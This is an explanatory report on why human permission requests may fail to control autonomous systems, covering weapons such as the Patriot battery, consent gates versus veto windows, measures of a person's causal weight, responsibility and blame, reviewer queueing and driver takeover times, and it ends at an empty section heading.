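# When asking a human for permission no longer controls an autonomous system: speed, tight coupling and limited access

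## Permission requests and the demand for meaningful human control

A permission request is a message in which an autonomous system asks a person to allow a particular action. The system may wait for approval, or it may go ahead unless the person objects. An air-defence battery, for example, may show its crew a target and wait for approval to fire, and a software agent may ask its user before it deletes a folder. Designers build these requests into hazardous systems so that a person keeps control of the actions that matter most. Much of the diplomatic argument about autonomous weapons since 2013 concerns how real that control is. A request does not always give the person control, because they may answer it conscientiously and still have no effect on what happens next.

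The Patriot, a missile battery that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles, shows how a request travels from sensor to effect. The radar detects an object, and the computer starts a track, a running estimate of the object's position and heading. The computer uses the track to work out what the object probably is. If it looks like an incoming missile, the console shows the crew a threat and a recommended engagement, which is the system's request for permission. If the operator approves, the launcher fires, and an interceptor reaches the object some seconds later, whether or not the computer identified it correctly. The point of no return is the last moment at which a refusal can still prevent the effect. If nobody can recall or destroy the interceptor in flight, that moment is the launch.

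The same missile battery, with the same radar and operator, can either hold fire or launch when the operator freezes, depending on its mode. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, written by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, so freezing prevents it. In automatic mode, the missile launches unless the operator rejects the computer's decision within about 15 seconds. The paper adds that crews typically left the battery in automatic mode.

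### What counts as an autonomous system

Loosely, a system is autonomous to the extent that it chooses and carries out actions without a person steering each one. Most of the debate uses a sharper definition, specific to weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has switched it on, can select targets and engage them (use force against them) "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "human operator", but the change seems to matter little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

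The American definition depends on what a system does, not on how intelligent it is. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, contrast it with British military doctrine, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and so, in their judgement, excluded every existing weapon. The American definition covers a good deal of old hardware, including Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets; the Harpy NG, a munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy; and arguably even landmines, though the directive excludes mines from its scope. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the definition too inclusive because it groups defences that nobody objects to with weapons that worry almost everyone. This breadth does no harm for questions about permission, because even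 a simple machine can act too fast for its operator to control.

The directive has two further categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets but is designed to let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

### In, on and out of the loop

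Engineers and journalists more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the cycle halts until the person does something. With a human on the loop, the machine runs the cycle while the person watches and can interrupt. With the human out of the loop, the machine runs the cycle and nobody can interrupt it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

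In the Pentagon's terms, a "fire and forget" homing missile can count as semi-autonomous because an operator picked its target, even though it operates without further human approval after launch. A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous, even though that person can override it.

A drone's hardware does not determine whether its operator is in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator made the final decision on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. The operator's role depends on operating procedure as well as design, and procedures can change faster than aircraft.

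The terms used for human control are loose enough that officials and scholars disagree about what American policy requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in 2026 that, under the department's directive on autonomous weapons, a human operator has always been in the loop. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already called that requirement a myth. The directive's text supports Horowitz. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop, and it exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. These categories may change, since according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and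 ordered annual reviews after that.

### Consent gates and veto windows

A finer scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. A person on the surface and a computer share the work of searching for objects and handling them, and Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways of sharing it on ten levels. The table below paraphrases the wording of the scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used in 2000. The right-hand column is new to this report.

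| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options (2), a short list (3) or one suggestion (4) | Nothing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when it sees fit (9) | The action has already happened |
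| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action has already happened |

Permission requests belong to levels 5 and 6, because at lower levels a person carries out the action and at higher levels the computer acts without asking. Level 5 is a consent gate, where the system may act only after a person says yes. Level 6 is a veto window, where the system acts unless a person says no within a set time. The Patriot's two modes are a standard example of this pair, and Cummings and colleagues call them by their older names, management by consent and management by exception.

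In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer told the person about an action in plenty of time to stop it, but the 2000 version gives the person a restricted time to veto it. A ten-minute window and a half-second window both fit the later description, though half a second is too short for a meaningful veto.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single number leaves out too much. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out) and allowed each stage its own level of automation. This matters for permission because a request usually comes at the end of the chain. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode must approve a launch, but by then the radar and the computer have already acquired the information and done most of the analysis. Cummings and colleagues report that Patriot batteries close to one another could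 produce false targets on the screen, so an operator could genuinely consent to an attack on something that isn't there.

### Why the default action matters

The basic difference between the gate and the window is their default action, meaning what the system does when no answer arrives or the link to the person is lost. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, wrote a scenario for the Modern War Institute at West Point in which the outcome depends entirely on this default. An armed drone detects enemy fighters in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It alerts its operators and requests authorisation to strike. With three seconds of good conditions left, the operator is still deciding. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die.

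The drone in this story asks for permission as if it needed consent to fire (a consent gate), but it fires unless the operator objects (a veto window). A person can't tell from the wording of a request which of the two applies. They find out only when they don't answer, and by then it may be too late. If the default had been to hold fire, the same hesitation would have let the vehicle go. The choice of default, which somebody made before the drone took off, therefore decided the outcome. Trabucco thinks the public would be wrong to look only at the operator, because designers and campaign planners also shape the outcome. One of the main disputes between rival theories is whether their earlier choices can count as human control.

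Doing nothing until a human answers can be dangerous. If a ship's defensive gun waits for permission that comes too late, the crew may die. The American directive allows for this situation. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against attacks that are "time-critical" or too numerous at once, provided they fire at materiel and not at people. Civilian machines have the same problem. If a driver doesn't answer, stopping the car in a motorway lane may be a bad default.

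If the communications link fails, a system behind a consent gate holds because it cannot receive approval, but a system with a veto window proceeds as if no human were in the loop, because no refusal can reach it. The U.S. Department of Defense partly addressed this in the 2012 version of its directive, since replaced, which barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or seek more input from the operator.

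Just Security describes other designs that can still attack after losing the link to their operator. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets by itself when jamming has cut radio control. An enemy who jams the link in effect triggers the default action.

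### The demand for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons. According to Trabucco, the organisation named three elements in a 2013 report. First, the operator and those who plan an attack need adequate information about the target, the setting and the likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In the terms used above, the second element requires a consent gate and rules out a veto window.

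Others had written about human control of weapons before, but Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate. They offer three reasons why the idea appealed to governments that had no interest in a ban. People without technical training can understand it. It is ambiguous enough that states with different positions can all sign up to it. It also replaces the intractable question of where automation ends and autonomy begins with one that negotiators can make progress on, namely what kind of control people should keep and how much. In September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states backed the phrase "meaningful human control" in a joint statement.

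People who agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" still disagree about what it requires. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, drawing on a survey by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund, reports proposals ranging from an ability to cancel or suspend an attack, to "sufficient time for deliberation", to direct control "at all times".

Writers on automated driving, medicine and software have since adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". The third of Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasons probably explains much of this, although they were writing about weapons. The question of what control people should keep applies to any machine that can act by itself and do harm, whether the person involved is a driver whose car returns control to them, a doctor who signs off a computer's reading of a scan, or a programmer asked to approve a coding agent's command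 on a live server.

One of Trabucco's criticisms of Article 36's list applies to all these cases. She argues that accountability comes into play after an attack, while meaningful control has to affect what the system does. A record of approval can exist without such control. The log of a weapon or software agent may accurately show that a named person approved an action at a certain second, even though a refusal at that second would not have changed what the system did. The person's reasons for approving then make no difference either.

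Three conditions, separately or together, can stop a permission request from giving a human control. The system may act so fast that its action becomes irreversible before a person can notice the request, understand it, decide and act. Its processes may be tightly coupled, with so little slack between them that a single approval sets off further actions before anyone can step in. Or the person's access may be so limited that they cannot reach the system, see what the decision depends on, or make a refusal take effect.

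## What it means for a permission to have causal weight

The causal weight of a permission is how much the person's answer, and the reasons behind it, change what the system does. A permission has causal weight only if it meets two conditions. The outcome must depend on the answer, so that a refusal prevents what an approval would have allowed. The answer must also depend on the merits of the request, so that the person is more likely to refuse a bad request than a good one. A permission can meet either condition without meeting the other.

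### Four test cases

Suppose a software agent tidies a company's server and asks an administrator before deleting each folder. A request is good if nobody needs the folder any more and bad otherwise.

If a fault makes the agent delete the folder whatever the administrator clicks, her refusals have no effect, even if she reads every request carefully and refuses exactly the right ones. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call such choices "pseudo-options" and include a malfunctioning stop button among their examples.

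Suppose the agent is repaired so that a refusal would work, but the new reviewer approves everything. The contents of the folder then have no influence on what happens to it. The reviewer need not be lazy for this to happen. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently, perhaps because they lack the time, expertise or evidence.

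An administrator could toss a coin to decide whether to approve each folder's deletion. He would block about half the deletions, so the outcome would depend on his answers. But he would be as likely to save a useless folder as a needed one, and the company would lose nothing by replacing him with a random number generator.

An administrator might check every folder properly and be willing to refuse a bad request, but never receive one. Her log would contain only approvals, like the log of an administrator who would approve anything. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, discuss a similar reviewer, who watches a system and has the power to stop it. They accept that her decision not to intervene makes no causal difference to the actual output, but argue that it still matters because she would have prevented a defective output.

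Causal weight therefore has to depend on what would happen across a range of possible requests, including some that never arrive. This is a problem for definitions based on results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the occurrence and severity of harm. Read strictly, that definition would count the careful administrator's oversight as ineffective until the agent makes its first mistake.

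Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power links the person's answer to the outcome, and the person needs the other three to answer each request on its merits. In their example of someone who lacks self-control, the job of overseeing autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

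### Tests for a single event

The usual way to decide whether an act caused an outcome is the but-for test, which checks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. If an operator approves a launch through a working consent gate, the approval is a cause of the launch because the missile would have stayed on its rail without it.

The test fails when several acts would each have been enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter passes the but-for test, since the result would have been the same if any one of them had switched, and yet the votes together obviously caused the victory. Their solution is a degree of responsibility, also called a pivotality measure:

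degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make the score 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would then be decisive. N is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual score is 6–5, N is 0 and each of the six voters for the winner has a degree of 1. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

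The measure also applies to permissions that involve several people. If any one of three officers can authorise a strike and all three do, each has a degree of 1/3, because the strike would depend on one officer's approval only if the other two withheld theirs. If the system needs all three approvals, each officer has a degree of 1.

These numbers depend on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that an act can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one, and that the definition does not determine which model to use. Nobody can conclude that smoking caused a cancer from a model with no variable for smoking. Similarly, if a model of a missile launch leaves out the choice of default action, nobody can use it to show that the people who chose the default were among the causes.

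Pivotality has a more basic limitation for permissions because it covers only the link between the answer and the outcome. The administrator who approves everything and the careful administrator both have a degree of responsibility of 1 for every deletion.

The measure also suits investigators better than designers. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018; final version 2020) object that it works backwards from a known set of actions and a known outcome. Someone designing a permission request has no such event to examine, and needs to know how much difference the person will make on average over future requests, which will vary partly by chance. Voters can also stand in for one another, whereas an operator and a machine usually do different parts of a job and rely on each other's work.

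### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer, who are industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure instead the share of the system's behaviour that the machine's own processing leaves unexplained. In the simple case where a machine classifies objects and a person decides whether to engage them, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome for an object (engaged or not), and Y is the machine's classification of it (target or not). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an outcome is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain event has 0, and an event with a 20% chance has about 0.72. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once the machine's classification is known. The person's share is 0 if the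 classification determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it.

Suppose a machine examines 1,000 objects and flags 200 of them as targets. One operator engages 198 of the flagged objects and 8 of the other 800. Anyone who knows whether the machine flagged an object can predict her decision with 99% confidence, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty. She engages 206 of the 1,000 objects, so the total uncertainty about the outcome is 0.734 bits. Her share of the total is 0.081/0.734, or about 11%.

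Another operator engages 160 of the 200 flagged objects and 40 of the 800 unflagged ones. The remaining uncertainty is 0.722 bits for a flagged object and 0.286 bits for an unflagged one, which gives a weighted average of 0.374 bits. He engages 200 of the 1,000 objects in all, so the total uncertainty is 0.722 bits and his share is 0.374/0.722, or about 52%.

Douer and Meyer then asked what share an ideal operator would have. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, has a separate source of information about each object, and considers each kind of mistake as bad as the machine's designers do. The result depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. They measured this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average signal from a target and the average signal from anything else.

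When the machine discriminates more than twice as well as the person, the person's share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. When the person discriminates more than three times as well as the machine, the person accounts for almost everything. If the two are equally good, the person's share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what a person already knows.

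The ideal operator's share is low even when the gate works and no one is hurried, because deferring to a better machine is sensible. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile", and on their assumptions this seems right. But in the same model, the share rises when the person has information that the machine lacks or when the two weigh errors differently. Even with a machine three times as discriminating, an operator whose threshold for engaging differs from the machine's by more than a factor of ten has a share of 40–50%.

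In their model, a consent gate and a veto window can give the person exactly the same share. This is compatible with Baum and Laux's view that moving from an approval requirement to a veto changes the kind of causal role the person has, because the model does not include time pressure. In the model, the operator always decides in time, so the default action never comes into play.

### The laboratory test

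In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether real people behave like the ideal operator by giving 60 students a simulated quality-control job. In each trial, the student saw a rectangle and had to judge whether it came from a group of mostly shorter rectangles (intact items) or mostly longer ones (defective items). A small square turned red or green to show an automatic aid's classification. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the students' own task by changing how much the two groups overlapped. Every student did 100 trials with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 with each were mainly for practice. In a second experiment, another 30 students all had the harder task and a strong aid.

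| Student's own ability | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, but much readier to call an item defective | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, although this is based on only six pairs of numbers. Despite the high correlation, in both experiments weak students with a strong aid contributed more than three times as much as the model predicted.

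In the first experiment, these students' extra contribution made the results worse. They and their aid together discriminated less well than the aid alone (2.0 standard deviations against 2.3), so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. A large human share in the outcome is therefore not evidence that the human improved it.

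### What the model leaves out

The formula counts any departure from the machine's classification as a human contribution, so the problem extends beyond overconfident students. If an operator ignores the machine and tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 objects, the machine's classification does not help predict the outcome, and the operator's share is 100%. The operator with the 52% share in the earlier example rejected 40 flagged objects and engaged 40 unflagged ones. His share would be the same whether those 80 decisions corrected 80 errors or introduced 80.

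Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time. It also assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities stay constant, but they change when an operator is still learning or getting tired. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals until performance settles.

No one can compute the share for a single past event either, because one event isn't enough to estimate probabilities. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures for such events. One compares the beliefs on which the person acted with the beliefs they would have formed from the machine's information alone, and from their own information alone. It is 0 if the machine's information fully accounts for the person's beliefs and 1 if the person's own information does. The other measure scores how reasonable the chosen action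 was, given everything the person knew, with 1 for the best available choice. Both measures are useful for an inquiry, but a designer can't use them to determine whether the next refusal will work.

### A simple measure of causal weight

A measure of causal weight should be zero for the coin-tosser as well as for the man who approves everything. The following one is new to this report, and its purpose is to illustrate the idea, not to replace the model above. Let W be the chance that the system carries out a good request minus the chance that it carries out a bad one. Then:

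W = t × o × (h − f)

In this formula,

- t is the chance that the person answers in time;
- o is the chance that a timely refusal takes effect;
- h is the share of bad requests that the person refuses;
- f is the share of good requests that the person refuses.

With a veto window, the system acts unless a refusal arrives in time and takes effect. This happens to a bad request with probability t × o × h, so the request goes ahead with probability 1 − toh. A good request goes ahead with probability 1 − tof. Subtracting the first probability of going ahead from the second gives to(h − f), which is W.

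With a consent gate, nothing happens unless the person answers in time. If they do, the request goes ahead unless they refuse and the refusal takes effect. A bad request therefore goes ahead with probability t(1 − oh) and a good one with probability t(1 − of). The difference is again to(h − f). The two arrangements have the same W because the default action in each applies equally to good and bad requests.

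Suppose an operator answers 80% of requests in time and 90% of timely refusals take effect. The operator refuses half of the bad requests and 5% of the good ones, so h − f is 0.45. Then W = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.32, which means a good request is about 32 percentage points more likely to go ahead than a bad one.

That figure doesn't determine how much harm results. With these numbers, a veto window lets through 64 of every 100 bad requests and about 96 of every 100 good ones, while a consent gate lets through only 44 of the bad and 76 of the good. Someone choosing between them has to weigh the damage from bad actions against the benefit lost when useful actions don't happen.

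Because the formula multiplies its terms, one low term is enough to make W low. If only a tenth of answers arrive in time, W cannot exceed 0.1, however well the organisation trains its reviewers. Speed lowers t. Limited access can lower o, if a refusal does not reach the system, or h − f, if the person cannot see what makes a request bad. Tight coupling is harder to capture, because W describes one request at a time. If an approval sets off ten further actions that nobody asks about, the person gets no chance to refuse them individually, and a high W for the original request is weak evidence that the person controls them.

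The multiplication also assumes independence. A timely answer must be equally likely for good and bad requests and for approvals and refusals, and a refusal must be equally likely to take effect whether the request was good or bad. Real cases will often violate this assumption. Bad requests may be harder to judge and so take longer. With a veto window, many of them would then go ahead before anyone objects, and the formula would overstate W. With a consent gate, the same delay would leave them on hold, and the formula would understate the difference between good and bad requests.

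The measure treats the four administrators as follows, alongside the two older ones.

| Administrator | Degree of responsibility for a deletion | Share in Douer and Meyer's model | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals have no effect | 0 | 0 | 0, because o = 0 |
| Approves everything | 1 | 0 | 0, because h = f = 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | Above 0 | 0, because h = f |
| Careful, but no bad requests so far | 1 | 0 | High |

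Only W distinguishes the careful administrator from the rest, but it is hard to estimate. Her log contains no bad requests, so it can't be used to estimate h. Someone would have to send her a few requests known to be bad, with their effects blocked (a seeded test). They would also need timed records to estimate t and trial refusals to estimate o. And they would have to agree on which requests are bad, which is easy when the request concerns a folder somebody needs and much harder when it concerns a strike whose lawfulness is disputed. Because W counts all bad requests equally, a reviewer with a W of 0.9 could still approve the worst request of the year.

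### Authority, liability and blame

A person can have the right to decide without having any causal weight. American aviation rules make the pilot in command the "final authority" over the operation of an aircraft. Yet *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the flight computer of an Airbus in normal mode overrides any control input that would stall the aircraft. The override doesn't change the pilot's legal authority. Douer and Meyer point out that an organisation grants authority in advance, while a person's actual influence also depends on chance and on how good the machine is. An operator may therefore be free to overrule every recommendation and still have almost no effect on the results.

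Legal liability is another separate question. In August 2025 a jury reached a verdict on a fatal 2019 crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, but Tesla still had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026) reports that a federal judge later denied Tesla's motion to set the verdict aside.

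The 67% is the driver's share of responsibility for one past crash, as the jury divided it. It doesn't measure the driver's causal weight, which concerns how a person's answers would change outcomes over many requests. Courts also use rules that engineers would not use to measure influence. Under the general rule in tort law, as Douer and Meyer explain it, a court treats a cause as certain once it is more probable than not, and awards damages in full or not at all. Comparative responsibility, which divides the damages between parties, is a response to the crudeness of that rule.

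Blame depends heavily on what people knew. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. Under Chockler and Halpern's definitions, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each accepted a one-in-ten chance of being the killer. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can be morally responsible for an outcome they could not have changed.

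After an accident, the public often blames whoever was closest to the controls. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, calls such an operator a "liability sink".

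One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps still supplying it. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. In the terms used here, the outcome depended heavily on what they did, but their instruments prevented them from basing their decisions on the facts.

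In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had also failed to brake in time.

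Elish acknowledges that the idea has limits. It concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and she does not address theories of legal liability. It also does not apply to every automated system. When a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiry had assigned the fault to the manufacturer.

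*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), a small study of a cheese factory in Israel, compares a calculated causal share with people's judgements of blame. In the factory, an alert tells the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, the alert is false for one of the 30 containers, and an operator who follows it floods good milk with detergent. But 99.975% of alerts are correct. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the container is almost certainly empty, and the expected loss from cleaning it is about 11 shekels, while going to look costs almost 750. The best policy is always to follow the alert, so the Responsibility Quantification model gives the operator a causal share of exactly zero.

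The researchers then described a costly false alarm to five people at the factory, each with a different job. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible because he could have called and asked, and the quality manager and the finance chief gave similar scores. Five people are too few to show how common this reaction is. The managers had grounds for their view, because the milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button, and he did have a way to check. They were judging one event, in which his action was decisive, while the model averages over thousands of alerts, for which following the machine was right.

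## Speed: when a decision needs more time than there is

To answer a permission request in time, a person must notice it, understand it, decide and act before the point of no return. If this takes longer than the time available, even a well-judged answer has no effect.

Suppose a software agent will restart a company's live database 60 seconds after alerting the engineer on call, unless she refuses. The alert takes 5 seconds to reach her phone, she notices it 15 seconds later, and she needs another 10 to unlock the phone and open the request. She then takes 35 seconds to find out that customers are in the middle of paying, and 5 to press "refuse". By then 70 seconds have passed and the restart has begun. Her check alone would have fit within the limit, but receiving, opening and answering the request took another 35 seconds. If her refusal also needs 3 seconds to reach the server, she would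 have to press the button within 57 seconds of the alert being sent.

When analysts of nuclear accidents work out how long an operator has to respond, they start counting before the operator knows that anything is wrong. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a window that opens when the reactor shuts down and closes when the accident reaches an undesired end state. The delay before the first warning sign, the diagnosis and the physical action all use up part of that window. Permission requests also use up time before the person sees them. If a machine has a minute to act and takes 50 seconds to work out what to propose, the person has ten seconds to decide.

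### What a late answer does

With a veto window, the system acts unless someone refuses in time, so a late answer has the same effect as approval, even if the answer is no.

With a consent gate, the system is still waiting when a late answer arrives, so only a late approval can do harm. The deadline here is the last moment at which the facts in the request still justify the action. If the gate stays open after that, an operator may approve a strike on a vehicle that was on an empty road when the request arrived but is now outside a school. A consent gate therefore needs an expiry time, after which approval no longer counts. With one in place, the default action applies in both arrangements when an answer is late.

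### Workload and queues

A person who could easily answer one request in time may fail when several arrive together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to consider this when a company proposes to run a nuclear plant with fewer staff. In its guidance for reviewers, the NRC (2016) warns that high workload can delay a task until it is too late or cause the crew to miss it. Even a crew that finishes everything on time may have little margin left for a further complication.

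A standard result from queueing theory shows how quickly the delays build up. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute. One reviewer answers them in order, and can complete μ reviews a minute on average. The chance that a request receives its answer within d minutes of arriving is:

P(answer within d) = 1 − e^(−(μ−λ)d)

The important term is μ − λ, the reviewer's spare capacity. A new request waits for the requests ahead of it and then for its own review, which together take an average of 1/(μ − λ) minutes in this model. The table gives results for a reviewer who takes an average of one minute per request (μ = 1) and a deadline of three minutes (d = 3).

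| Requests a minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from request to answer | Answered within three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 1.25 minutes | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 minutes | 78% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 minutes | 26% |
| 1 or more | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards 0% |

From the second row to the third, the number of requests rises by 80%, but the average time to an answer becomes five times as long. At 0.9 requests a minute, a reviewer with perfect judgement would still let 74 of every 100 bad requests through a veto window, because the answers would come too late. A manager might not notice the problem, because the reviewer spends an average of one minute on each request, a third of the deadline, and is idle for a tenth of the shift.

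If a reviewer can clear one request a minute, the backlog grows when requests arrive faster than that. It also grows without limit when requests arrive at random and average exactly one a minute. The reviewer would have to work every minute to keep up, but the queue is sometimes empty, and the reviewer can't use those idle minutes to clear requests that haven't arrived yet.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer never tires or hurries, and keeps answering requests after their deadlines have passed. Real systems will depart from all of these assumptions. A single fault can produce a burst of requests, which makes the delays worse than in the table. Discarding expired requests would stop the backlog from growing indefinitely,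 but the system would then take the default action for every discarded request. Reviewers under pressure may also speed up, which gets more answers in on time but probably makes them worse.

Adding a second, equally fast reviewer raises the share of requests answered within three minutes from 26% to 81%. This assumes that a dispatcher sends each request to one of the two at random, so each reviewer receives 0.45 requests a minute.

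### How quickly drivers respond

Some of the best measurements of human response times come from cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions. When such a car approaches the limit of what it can handle, it asks the driver to take over, and researchers time the driver's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Almost all the experiments used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. They measured the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

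The experiments yielded 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over than those who were not. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. The average was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent, which suggests that drivers take longer partly because they have time to. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

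The average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline because some drivers need much longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and point out that takeover times are typically skewed in this way. In ten studies that recommended how much time a car should give its driver, the recommended time exceeded the takeover time by 6.00 seconds on average, while the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds.

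One reason for such a large buffer is that takeover time, as Liang and colleagues define it, ends with the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The driver then still has to understand the traffic and steer round whatever is ahead. Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds, but a 2013 study found that drivers with that much time had poor awareness of their situation.

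Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point. They may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, so Liang and colleagues favour a deadline that adapts to the driver and the road.

These experiments probably understate the time that a permission request needs. A driver who takes over can brake first and work out the details afterwards, but a reviewer has to judge whether the proposed action is right before answering. A three-second veto window might be long enough for an average driver to react, but it would be too short for anyone to judge the action properly.

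### How long operators need

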